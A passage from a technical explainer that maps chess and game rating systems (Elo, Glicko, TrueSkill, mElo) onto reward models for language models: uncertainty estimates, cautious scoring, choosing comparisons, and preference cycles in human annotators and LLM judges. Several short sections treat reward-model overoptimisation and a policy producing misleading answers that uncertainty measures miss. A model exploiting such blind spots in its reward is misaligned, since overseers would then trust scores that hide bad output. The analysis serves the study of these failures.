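The checkable answers clearly made the rankings more stable, but the rankings lost information about what people prefer. With the public reward model, the joint fit correctly predicted the better reward model's preferences on 59% to 61% of pairs, while a fit that used only the benchmark answers did so on 64% to 73%. The ranking stayed stable largely because it followed the benchmarks. Checkable answers are also of little use for judging poems or tone, where reward models matter most.

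The method sets the average ability of the 18 models to zero after each step. Li and colleagues say this keeps abilities comparable across fits, which is true only while the group of models stays the same. Replacing a model at −1.8 with one at +1.8 would lower every other model's reported ability by 0.2. The fit also treats two responses as failures when both have low rewards compared with the responses to all other questions. That rule depends on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards, which the rest of the method avoids by using differences between rewards for the same prompt.

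Holding the difficulties of old questions fixed would solve the problem of the changing group by making those questions anchors. Li and colleagues did this when they tested how few questions they needed, keeping each question's difficulty and sharpness from the full fit and re-estimating only the models' abilities. The ranking from the most informative 10% of questions had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the full ranking in all three subjects. A small set of anchors can therefore be enough if its questions separate the models well, but developers must reselect the set as models improve, because a question that every model answers correctly no longer separates them.

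## Tracking how uncertain each score is

Elo treats two chess players' ratings of 1700 as equally reliable, even if one player competes every week and the other has not played for years. If they play each other with K = 20, the winner gains 10 points and the loser drops 10. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls this equal treatment Elo's fundamental weakness.

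Chess organisations used to call a rating provisional until the player had played about 20 games. *Vek-splanation of the Glicko Ratings System*, a help page of the Free Internet Chess Server, explains why the server stopped dividing ratings into provisional and established, with a formula for each. The server adopted Glicko, which gives every rating a measure of uncertainty and uses one formula for all players.

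### The Glicko update

Glicko gives each player a rating r and a rating deviation RD, which expresses the uncertainty in the rating as a standard deviation. The player's true strength has about a 95% chance of being within two RDs of the rating. For a player rated 1700, that range is 1600 to 1800 if the RD is 50, and 1300 to 2100 if the RD is 200.

Glicko takes all the games in a rating period, such as a month, and treats them as simultaneous. For each opponent j it first computes a discount:

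g(RD(j)) = 1 / √(1 + 3q² RD(j)² / π²), where q = ln 10 / 400 ≈ 0.00576

The discount shrinks the rating difference in the expected score:

E(j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g(RD(j)) × (r − r(j)) / 400))

Bandyopadhyay and Mukherjee (2026), in *An Augmented Rating System for Test Cricket*, explain where the constants come from. The logistic curve has a variance of π²/3, and the opponent's uncertainty adds to it, which flattens the curve. The discount factor is 1 for an opponent whose strength is known exactly, 0.84 for a rating deviation (RD) of 200 and 0.67 for an RD of 350. A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 0.76 against an opponent whose strength is known exactly, but 0.68 against one with an RD of 350.

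The remaining formulas update the deviation and the rating. With s(j) as the actual result of game j,

1/d² = q² × Σ g(RD(j))² × E(j) × (1 − E(j))

new RD = 1 / √(1/RD² + 1/d²)

new r = r + q × (new RD)² × Σ g(RD(j)) × (s(j) − E(j))

Glicko adds the information from the period's games, 1/d², to the information already in the rating, 1/RD². Games against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are known precisely contribute most. The last line is the Elo update with a K-factor, q × (new RD)², that depends on the evidence. It is about 130 when the new RD is 150, and 14 when the new RD is 50.

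Glickman's standard example, which programmers use to test their code (as in a Rust program listed on Rust Digger), has a player rated 1500 with an RD of 200. The player beats one opponent and loses to two:

| Opponent | Result | Discount | Expected score | Effect on rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400, RD 30 | Win | 0.995 | 0.639 | +47.4 |
| 1550, RD 100 | Loss | 0.953 | 0.432 | −54.3 |
| 1700, RD 300 | Loss | 0.724 | 0.303 | −28.9 |

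The sum in the formula for 1/d² is 0.562, so d is 232. The new RD is 1 / √(1/200² + 1/232²) = 151.4, which makes the multiplier 131.9. The three effects add up to −35.9, so the new rating is 1464.1.

In the example of the two players rated 1700, suppose the regular player has an RD of 30 and the returning player an RD of 200. If the returning player wins, Glicko raises that player's rating by 86 points and lowers the regular player's by only 2. Glickman justifies the imbalance on the FICS page by explaining that a win over a precisely rated player is strong evidence about the winner's strength, while a loss to somebody of unknown strength is weak evidence about the loser's. He expects the gains and losses to balance across the pool, since uncertain players should lose such games as often as they win them. FICS departs from the formula by never letting the K-factor fall below 16, so the regular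 player would lose 8 points there.

### Growing uncertainty during inactivity

A player who stops competing keeps the same rating, but the deviation grows. After each rating period the original system sets

RD = √(RD² + c²)

up to a maximum of 350, the value for a newcomer. If c is 34.6, an inactive player's RD rises from 50 to 120 after ten periods, 180 after 25 and 350 after 100. The operators choose the c that gives the best predictions.

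Using one value of c for every player is a simplification. *Glicko-Boost*, a later version that Glickman entered in a prediction contest, lets the growth in uncertainty depend on the player's rating, because stronger players may be more stable.

Glicko-2 goes further and gives every player a separate volatility, ω, the standard deviation of the change in strength expected over one period. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024), which converts ratings into difficulty labels for test questions, notes that the chess site Lichess uses Glicko-2 for puzzles as well as players. The system works in natural units, with μ = (r − 1500) / 173.7 and φ = RD / 173.7, and computes two quantities from the period's games:

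v = 1 / Σ g(j)² × E(j) × (1 − E(j))

Δ = v × Σ g(j) × (s(j) − E(j))

Here g(j) is the same discount as before. Δ is the improvement that the games suggest, and v is the variance of that estimate. The new volatility is e^(x/2), where x solves

e^x × (Δ² − φ² − v − e^x) / (2(φ² + v + e^x)²) = (x − ln ω²) / τ²

and τ, usually between 0.3 and 1.2, limits how fast the volatility can change. The volatility rises when Δ² exceeds φ² + v + ω², which means that the results were more surprising than luck and the existing uncertainty would explain. The last step enlarges the deviation and then applies the Glicko update:

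φ* = √(φ² + (new ω)²)

new φ = 1 / √(1/φ*² + 1/v)

new μ = μ + (new φ)² × Σ g(j) × (s(j) − E(j))

With the usual starting volatility of 0.06, or about 10 Elo points per period, Glickman's example again ends at 1464, with an RD of 151.5. Volatility changes slowly. If a player with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 50 wins ten games in a row against opponents with the same figures, volatility at τ = 0.5 rises only from 0.0600 to 0.0602, which barely affects how far the rating moves. Volatility matters more after many erratic periods, and players can exploit it by producing erratic results on purpose.

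*Glicko-Boost* reacts faster to unexpectedly strong results. If a player beats expectations by more than 1.96 standard errors in a month, the system raises the player's rating deviation (RD) and rates the month again. In Glickman's illustration, a player rated 2075 scores 5.5 out of 6 against opponents rated about 200 points higher. The boost raises the RD from 120 to 153, and the final rating is 2330 instead of the 2265 it would be without the boost.

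Glicko-2 also assumes that games arrive in batches. *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*, a post on the Lichess blog, objects that the site rates games one at a time without defining a rating period.

### TrueSkill's cautious display

Microsoft needed ratings for Xbox games in which teams or many players compete at once. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes each player's skill by a normal curve with a mean and a standard deviation. A newcomer starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3. If one newcomer beats another in a game without draws, the winner's mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations fall to 7.2.

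Xbox Live displayed neither of these numbers. It showed

displayed skill = mean − 3 × standard deviation

so every newcomer started at 0, and the two players above would show 7.6 and −0.8 after their game. A player with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 6 is displayed at 12, below a player with a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of 1, who is displayed at 24. Herbrich and colleagues chose this rule so that only players who were very probably strong could reach the top of a leaderboard. They call the displayed value the 1% lower quantile, but it is more cautious than that, since a normal curve has only 0.13% of its area more than three standard deviations below the mean.

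In tests on the beta version of Halo 2, TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner in 32.4% of one-on-one games and Elo in 33.2%. With small teams, TrueSkill did slightly worse than Elo. When each system had to predict the one-on-one games that the other rated closest, TrueSkill got 30.8% wrong and Elo 40.6%.

Tracking uncertainty may change a ranking very little. Bandyopadhyay and Mukherjee's version of Glicko ranked cricket teams in almost the same order as the official ratings, with rank correlations of 0.979 and 0.983. They say its advantages are the win probabilities and deviations it provides along with the ranking.

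### Annotator disagreement and lack of data

Like Elo, a standard reward model gives a score without a deviation. To add one, a developer has to separate two kinds of uncertainty that both push a predicted probability towards 50%.

If two chess players are rated 1600 and 1500, each with a rating deviation (RD) of 30, the favourite's expected score is only 0.64 because chess results vary from game to game, but the probability that the favourite is the stronger player is 99%. More games would bring that probability closer to 100% and leave the expected score at roughly 0.64.

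For a reward model, the variation between games corresponds to annotator disagreement, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty about the players' strengths corresponds to lack of data, or epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a developer has several plausible reward models that give probabilities p for the same pair, with an average of m. The total variance of the annotator's choice splits exactly into two parts:

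m(1 − m) = variance of p + average of p(1 − p)

If four reward models put the probability that an annotator prefers one response over another at 90%, 90%, 60% and 60%, the average is 75%. The total variance is then 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, of which 0.0225 comes from differences between the models. If all four predict 75%, the total is the same, but none of it comes from differences between the models. More comparisons would help in the first case, but in the second they would mostly confirm that one annotator in four prefers the other response.

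When each pair has only one label, the data don't directly show how much annotators disagree about that pair. The model has to infer that disagreement from the labels on similar pairs, so its estimate depends on which pairs it treats as similar.

### Three ways to attach a deviation to a reward

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained from different random starting points, and sometimes on different samples of the data. The developer uses the average of their scores as the reward and the standard deviation as the measure of uncertainty. Training many complete language models takes a lot of compute, so the reward models in most ensembles share one language model and differ only in a small part, such as the final layers.

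The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores can distort this measure. Suppose one member scores two responses at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 5 and 4. The members agree on the gap, but each response's score has a standard deviation of 2.1 across members. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, handles this with a training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in a pair towards zero. Computing the standard deviation of the gap would avoid the problem.

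A Laplace approximation needs only one model. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of features z that the language model computes, finds the best weights, and approximates the uncertainty around them by a normal curve. The width of the curve depends on the matrix

H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) × (z(chosen) − z(rejected))(z(chosen) − z(rejected))ᵀ

where λ is the strength of the prior, I is the identity matrix and p is the predicted probability for each training pair. The uncertainty of a reward is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), and replacing z with the difference between two responses' features gives the uncertainty of their gap.

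This is the Glicko deviation formula applied to features instead of players. H adds the information in each comparison to λ, just as Glicko adds the information in each game to 1/RD². Glicko's update also relies on large-sample approximations, according to *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023).

Suppose there is a single feature, λ = 1, and there are 100 comparisons. The two responses in each comparison differ by 1 in that feature, and p(1 − p) is 0.2 each time, so H = 1 + 100 × 0.2 = 21. The uncertainty in the score gap is then 1/√21 = 0.22 for a new pair that differs by 1, and 5/√21 = 1.09 for a pair that differs by 5. *RewardUQ* leaves out the factor p(1 − p) to save computation. In this example, that would raise H to 101 and reduce the uncertainty for the first pair from 0.22 to 0.10, so the developer has to rescale the uncertainty afterwards.

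A mean-variance model outputs an average reward and a variance for each response. It computes the probability that an annotator prefers one response by averaging over the random rewards, which gives a result closer to 50% than the gap between the average rewards alone implies. With a gap of 2 and a variance of 1.5 for each response, the probability is about 80% instead of 88%. This variance describes noise in the preferences, so more data would not remove it. It is also hard to estimate, because a gap of 1.4 with no variance also predicts 80%, and only the pattern across many responses can distinguish the two explanations.

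*RewardUQ* turns each response's reward r and uncertainty u into bounds on the probability that y beats y′:

lower bound = σ((r(y) − k u(y)) − (r(y′) + k u(y′)))

upper bound = σ((r(y) + k u(y)) − (r(y′) − k u(y′)))

A larger multiplier k widens the bounds. If the rewards are 2 and 1, both uncertainties are 0.3 and k is 2, the predicted preference probability of 73% has bounds of 45% and 90%. The formula combines the two errors as if they pointed in opposite directions. If the errors were independent, the bounds would be 54% and 86%. Errors shared by both responses would cancel.

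### What RewardUQ found

*RewardUQ* tested four methods. It describes mean-variance models but did not test them.

| Method | Where the uncertainty comes from | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on top of one language model | Frozen |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of small adjustments throughout the model | Adjusted |
| Dropout | 20 random deletions of features in a trained policy | Trained |
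| Laplace | Normal curve around one set of final weights | Frozen |

The researchers trained on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs and tested on RewardBench. They started from general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion, already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They ran the adapter and dropout methods only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute required.

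To rank the methods, they called a prediction confident when the reward intervals of the two responses did not overlap. If A is accuracy, CT the share of pairs that are confident and right, and CF the share that are confident and wrong, the score is

CT / (A + 0.2(1 − A)) − CF / ((1 − A) + 0.2A)

A model that is right on 80% of pairs, with CT = 40% and CF = 2%, scores 0.42, while an equally accurate model that is confident about every pair scores 0.40. The researchers also measured the expected calibration error and a corresponding error for the bounds, which counts only the cases where the observed rate falls outside them. Very wide bounds would have no error on this second measure, but they would leave no confident predictions and so score zero in the ranking.

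The Laplace method ranked highest in most settings, but it ranked behind the ensemble of heads on one of the three datasets. Model size and the choice of starting model affected the results most. The two methods that use a frozen language model did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model than when they started from a general model, where they did worse than the other two methods. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

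Calibration differed less between methods. With Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, all the methods had a calibration error below 10 percentage points and a bound error below 1 point. Across all settings, the bound error typically stayed below 4 points, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter model.

The Skywork models had been trained on about 400 times as many preference pairs as the smallest dataset contains, so their advantage may come largely from the extra data. Even so, the result supports the practical advice in *RewardUQ*, since most earlier studies started from general models. A developer would probably gain more from a better starting model than from a more elaborate uncertainty method.

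### An inactive player and a policy that has moved

Glicko widens the interval around an inactive player's rating because old results gradually stop describing the player. A reward model's comparisons also become outdated when the policy starts to write responses unlike those the annotators compared. Saved responses do not change as players do, so the policy's new responses are more like new players, to whom Glicko assigns a rating deviation (RD) of 350.

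A reward model has no such rule. The Laplace method widens the interval only if the new responses have unusual features. In the example above, a difference of 5 in the feature gave an uncertainty five times as large as a difference of 1. But if the policy produces a new kind of misleading answer, and the language model computes the same features for it as for a good answer, the interval will be as narrow as it is for familiar responses.

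Ensembles can fail in the same way. Each member's error has a part shared by all members and an individual part. The standard deviation across members measures only the individual part, and averaging reduces only that part. If the shared error is 0.5 and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the scores from an ensemble of 20 will have a standard deviation of about 0.2, while their average is still wrong by about 0.5. Members can share an error because they were trained on labels from the same annotators, who may all favour long answers, or because they are built on the same language model. The ten reward models that Christian and colleagues tested agreed with each other much more than with human voters, which suggests that even separately trained models can share errors.

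A developer could copy Glicko's rule and enlarge the uncertainty as the policy moves, whether or not the members disagree:

uncertainty² = u² + c² × distance from the compared responses

The KL divergence between the current policy and the one that wrote the compared responses is a more natural measure here than time. The constant c would be estimated from fresh human comparisons, as it is from game results in Glicko. Suppose the typical error in the gap between two scores was 0.3 at the start and 0.5 once the policy had moved 10 units of KL. Then c², the growth in squared error per unit, is (0.25 − 0.09) / 10 = 0.016, and the rule predicts an error of 0.64 at 20 units. The rule can't identify which responses have the wrong scores, so it complements an ensemble rather than replacing it.

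### Cautious scoring

TrueSkill's display suggests a way to use uncertainty in training, by rewarding the policy with r − k × u instead of r, where r is the reward, u is its uncertainty and k sets the size of the penalty. If one response has a reward of 3.0 and an uncertainty of 0.8, and another has 2.4 and 0.2, then with k = 2 their cautious scores are 1.4 and 2.0. The second response now scores higher because its reward is less uncertain. Some developers instead discard uncertain responses or use the lowest score in the ensemble.

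Disagreement about a prompt's constant can weaken the penalty. If this disagreement adds a standard deviation of 2 to both responses' rewards, their uncertainties become 2.15 and 2.01, and the first response scores higher again. Measuring each reward relative to the reward of a fixed reference response to the same prompt removes the constant.

Xbox players can raise their displayed skill by playing more games, even if their mean stays the same. A response's uncertainty falls only when someone collects more comparisons. Until then, cautious scoring discourages every unfamiliar response, including those that are better than anything in the data.

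Limited evidence suggests that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimisation. Among the papers that *RewardUQ* cites, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024) found that using the ensemble's lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement among its members, reduced overoptimisation. Those experiments used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. *Helping or Herding?* (2024) found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it, because all the members shared some errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in later training. *RewardUQ* did not use its reward models to provide the score in reinforcement learning, so its rankings do not show which method would work best there.

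### Choosing the next comparison

A rating system can also use uncertainty to choose which comparison to collect next. *ChessArena* (2025), which has language models play chess against each other, uses Glicko and picks the opponents that reduce a player's rating deviation (RD) fastest. The reduction grows with Glicko's 1/d² term, which is larger when the opponent has a similar rating and a low RD. New players reach an RD below 100 within about 30 games. The theoretical minimum is 12 games, for a newcomer who always meets equally strong opponents whose ratings are known exactly.

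Herbrich and colleagues are only partly right in arguing that fair matches are the most informative, because their results are hardest to predict. On TrueSkill's scale of match quality, which runs from 0 to 1, a match between two newcomers with equal means scores 0.45, and one between two equally matched veterans with standard deviations of 1 scores 0.97. Yet the newcomers' game reduces each player's variance by about 17.7, while the veterans' game reduces it by less than 0.02.

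Bober-Irizar, Dua and McGuinness (2024), in *Skill Issues*, note that always picking the match closest to 50–50 can waste games on teams that are simply equal. For Counter-Strike, they instead favor matches that are close to 50–50 but add a bonus for teams that have played few matches.

For a reward model with a Laplace approximation, the corresponding rule multiplies p(1 − p) by the squared uncertainty of the gap between the two scores and picks the pair with the largest result. When the scores are equal and the gap has little uncertainty, p(1 − p) is high but the squared uncertainty is low, so the rule does not pick that pair. D-optimal design, which did best in the tests by Shen and colleagues, applies the same idea to a whole batch of pairs.

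Those tests used simulated labels, and ensembles have a weaker record. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, people judged the clips on which the ensemble disagreed most, and on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that selecting by ensemble disagreement was no better than selecting at random. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its disagreement was only weakly related to its actual errors. They suspected the members were too similar because all came from one pretrained language model.

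## Testing whether preferences form cycles

Glicko and similar rating systems assume that each player has one true strength, and they estimate how far a rating may be from it. That assumption fails if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score both higher and lower than C. Collecting more comparisons makes the fitted scores more precise but does not correct this error.

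### Styles that counter each other and groups that disagree

In games, cycles arise when one style of play counters another. In a strategy game such as StarCraft II, an early attack can beat a player who is still building an economy, a strong economy can outlast a player who spends on defences, and defences can stop an early attack. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from computer Go. A version of AlphaGo that used a value network, which estimates who is winning, won 70% of its games against a version that used a policy network, which suggests moves. The policy version won all its games against another program, Zen, but Zen won 60% of its games against the value version.

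Preferences can form a cycle even if every annotator is perfectly consistent. Suppose three equal groups of annotators rank three responses as follows:

| Share of annotators | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each response wins half of its comparisons overall, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average log loss is 0.693, the same as chance, while the true probabilities would give 0.637. Any ranking of the three matches at most two of the three majorities, so breaking the tie gives at most 56% accuracy, compared with 67% for a model that predicts all three majorities correctly.

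*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this result for annotators who each have a strict ranking. A reward model can give the majority's choice the higher score in every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The proof doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry formula, so changing the loss function would not remove this limitation.

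The cycle in the example disappears if one group makes up more than half of the annotators, because the majorities then follow that group's ranking. With groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, the cycle remains but the scores are no longer equal. The fit puts B first, although 65% of the annotators prefer A to B. But disagreement alone doesn't usually produce a cycle. If three annotators each rank three responses at random, the majority preferences form a cycle only one time in 18.

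A single annotator can also have cyclic preferences. If the table's rankings of A, B and C were for accuracy, clarity and tone instead of for groups, an annotator who always picks the response that is better on two of the three criteria would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Similarly, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes some of a language model's apparently incoherent choices to the model following different consistent orderings on different occasions.

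### How copies change the ratings

When preferences form a cycle, the ratings depend on how many copies of each competitor are in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues start with three agents, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, all three get the same Elo rating. Adding a second copy of C gives B another opponent it almost always beats and A another it almost always loses to. In a Bradley-Terry fit, B then ends up about 180 Elo points above A, which implies that B beats A 74% of the time, although it actually does so only 1% of the time. With five copies of C, B's lead grows to about 490 points.

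If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, extra copies of a response would not change any rating gap, as Pukdee and colleagues' result on the choice of pairs implies. In the example with three groups of annotators, adding a second copy of response C puts B 58 points above A, although two thirds of the annotators prefer A to B. Preference datasets may contain many near-copies, because a policy often writes several similar responses to a prompt.

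Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which removes the effect of copies. It finds a mix of agents that no other mix can beat on average, then rates each agent by its average log-odds of winning against that mix. With A, B and C, the mix is one third of each. If a second copy of C is added, the two copies split C's third and no rating changes. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) used the method to choose opponents for evaluating game-playing agents. The method gave weight to three of ten trained teams, whose results against each other did not follow a single order.

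Ignoring copies of a task also has a drawback. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that if repeating a task has no effect, an evaluator cannot use repetition to mark the task as important. The method may also judge agents on only a few tasks, even when results on many are available.

### Consistent orders that one score cannot reproduce

Bradley-Terry scores can also fail when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes games where the players have a clear order but one score per player can't reproduce their win rates. Suppose player 1 wins 60% of games against each of players 2 and 3, while player 2 wins 90% against player 3. The order is 1, 2, 3. But player 2 wins more games overall, so the fit puts player 2 ahead of player 1 by 25 Elo points and predicts that player 1 wins only 46% of the games between them.

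Balduzzi and colleagues give an exact condition for Elo to fit. For every three players, the log-odds around the triangle must sum to zero:

ln(p(1 beats 2) / p(2 beats 1)) + ln(p(2 beats 3) / p(3 beats 2)) + ln(p(3 beats 1) / p(1 beats 3)) = 0

The sum is 0.41 + 2.20 − 0.41 = 2.20 in the consistent example and 3 × ln 2 = 2.08 in the cycle with three equal groups. Since the consistent order has the larger sum, a large sum shows that one score per item does not fit, but it does not show a cycle. In a cycle, all three terms have the same sign.

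Bertrand and colleagues fix the milder problem by giving each player a strength s and a consistency v, with

P(i beats j) = σ(v(i) × v(j) × (s(i) − s(j)))

If every v is positive, the stronger player is always the favourite, and v determines how reliably that player wins. Strengths of 4.05, 1.42 and 0, with consistencies of 0.10, 1.54 and 1, reproduce the three win rates in the example. Player 1 is the strongest but so inconsistent that they win only 60% of the time.

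They applied a more general form of this model that can also represent cycles to 4.7 million online chess games between strong players. When they kept only pairs of players who had met more than 80 times, they found a consistent order. StarCraft II looked less consistent than chess, even among pairs who had met more than 200 times. Pairs who meet that often are unusual, so the findings may not extend to all players.

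### Why rejecting Bradley-Terry does not prove cycles

Tang and colleagues rejected the Bradley-Terry model on all eight of their datasets, but the test cannot distinguish cycles from other violations of the model. It would also reject the model for a consistent order like the one above, or for players whose strength changed while the data were being collected. The Chatbot Arena dataset, with about 1.5 million votes, was also large enough for the test to detect a misfit that makes no practical difference.

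The result for the Arena votes is also less clear-cut than the others. The standard version of the test did not reject the model on those votes or on the card game Hearthstone. When Tang and colleagues replaced the single added score with two numbers per competitor, the test did reject it, with a p-value of 0.001 for the Arena. A further test, which allowed for matchmaking that depends on earlier results, rejected the model on all eight datasets with one learning rate and on six with another.

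Their prediction results say more about whether cycles matter. The vector system in this table gives each competitor eight numbers and can represent cycles:

| Dataset | Competitors | Games each | Elo log loss | Best one-number system | Vector system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 22,056 | 39 | 0.571 | 0.569 | 0.583 |
| Tennis | 7,245 | 53 | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 |
| Chess | 184,920 | 125 | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.639 |
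| Hearthstone | 27 | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.689 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 129 | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.660 | 0.661 |

A system with one main score per competitor had the lowest loss on seven of the eight datasets, although its lead on the Arena votes was less than 0.001. The exception was Hearthstone, where the competitors are types of card deck that often counter one another. Plain Elo beat the vector system on five of the eight datasets.

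Rating systems with fewer numbers to estimate tend to predict better when data are sparse. In Tang and colleagues' simulations of 100,000 games, Elo predicted better than more complex systems when there were 1,000 players, but those systems could outperform it when there were only 100. They put the threshold at roughly 1,000 games per player.

The Arena had far more games than that, yet vector scores gave no benefit. Even with hindsight, the best vector scores fitted the votes barely better than the best Bradley-Terry scores. Cycles between whole language models are probably rare or weak in these votes. Responses to a single prompt could still form cycles, because each model's score averages over many prompts.

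### Wrong orders from uneven matchmaking

A rating system can accurately predict the games that take place and still rank players incorrectly. Tang and colleagues prove that if every pair is equally likely to play, a Bradley-Terry fit with unlimited data ranks players by their average win rate. This order is correct when a stronger player does at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent. If some pairs play more often than others, the order can be wrong even when that condition holds.

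In their example, five players have a true order of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, but only four pairs ever meet:

| Pair | Win rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 beats 2 | 99% | 4.60 |
| 2 beats 4 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 4 beats 5 | 51% | 0.04 |
| 3 beats 5 | 99% | 4.60 |

The fit reproduces all four win rates exactly. It places player 2 0.89 above player 5 and player 3 4.60 above player 5, so it predicts that player 2 beats player 3 only 2% of the time, when the true rate is 60%. In a simulation with 10,000 games, the 90% interval ran from 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2 and from 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3. The order was still wrong, even though the intervals were narrow and far apart. Only games between players who had not met, such as players 2 and 3, would have revealed the error.

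### Cycle rates in language-model judges

Researchers have measured cycles mainly in language models that act as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models from 2023 to compare answers to instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. For each instruction, the researchers checked whether the judge's preferences among three models' answers formed a cycle. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured cycles in comparisons of long answers to questions.

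| Judge | Material | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval, three models far apart in quality | 4.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval, three closely matched models | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval, three models far apart in quality | 21.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval, three closely matched models | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o | Long-form answers | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | Long-form answers | 12.2% |
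| Gemini-2.5 | Long-form answers | 15.3% |

Noise alone can produce rates this high. A judge who tosses a coin for each of three pairs creates a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was close to random on this measure. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly creates a cycle 13% of the time when the three responses are spaced one point apart, and 3% of the time when they are spaced two points apart.

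Xu and colleagues reduced the noise by setting the judges' temperature to 0, showing each pair in both orders, and averaging the results. Much of the remaining noise came from position bias. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, swapping the answers changed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer cycles than showing each pair in one random order. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but increased the number of cycles.

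Some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles also appeared on instructions where swapping the order of the answers changed none of the preferences, so position bias cannot explain those cycles. The judge may apply different criteria to different pairs, as Xu and colleagues suggest, but it could also be making consistent errors about particular texts.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 language models, which form 1,140 groups of three. Smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% of comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. One score per model would therefore predict that GPT-4-Turbo wins 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Because of such differences, ranking the models by their win rate against a single opponent gave results that depended on the opponent. When the researchers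 used each of the 20 models as the opponent in turn, only 20% of models kept the same place in every ranking.

### Consistency within a run and between runs

A judge can avoid cycles and still be unreliable. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that picks a random ranking for each run and follows it perfectly. Its preferences never form a cycle within a run, but its rankings from different runs are unrelated. Another judge might give the same cyclic answers every time and so produce the same final ranking.

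One study tested three small open models (7 or 8 billion parameters) on deciding which homeless households or emergency patients should come first. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen had the most on three of them, yet its rankings were the most consistent between runs on all four. A low cycle rate is therefore not enough to show that a model's ranking is stable.

Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cycles stayed about the same as they added more cases, but this is not evidence against Bradley-Terry. The share should fall quickly under their Bradley-Terry model, in which each new case extends the range of scores. However, they varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets of the same data, and a random subset has the same expected share of cycles as the full set, whatever causes the cycles.

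### Cycle rates in human preferences

Cycle rates for human judgements of chatbot responses are much harder to find. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) state in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human preferences contain cycles, but they do not say how often. Ordinary preference datasets cannot show how common cycles are, because a response that appears in only one comparison cannot be part of a cycle, and an annotator who ranks several responses at once, as InstructGPT's annotators did, cannot produce one. The Arena votes are only indirect evidence, since they compare models over many prompts.

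Some developers treat cycles as labelling errors. The pipeline for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looks for sets of similar comparisons that contradict each other, then corrects them or gives them less weight. Its mix of human and machine labelling reached 93% agreement with people on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. This supports correcting noisy labels, but the same procedure could erase a real disagreement between groups of people. In the example with three groups, reversing the two-thirds preference for C over A would remove the cycle by applying the first group's ranking to everyone.

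### Vector scores

The multidimensional Elo rating, or mElo, of Balduzzi and colleagues keeps the ordinary rating r and adds a pair of numbers (a, b) for each player:

log-odds that i beats j = r(i) − r(j) + a(i) × b(j) − b(i) × a(j)

Swapping the players reverses the sign of the whole expression, so the two win probabilities still add to 1. The formula can represent the three equal groups if A, B and C have the same r and the pairs (0.89, 0), (−0.45, 0.77) and (−0.45, −0.77), which are evenly spaced around a circle. A then has about a two-thirds chance of beating B, as does B of beating C and C of beating A.

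The Go programs provide its clearest success. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted both systems to the results of eight programs, including the three that form the cycle:

| Match-up | Observed | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
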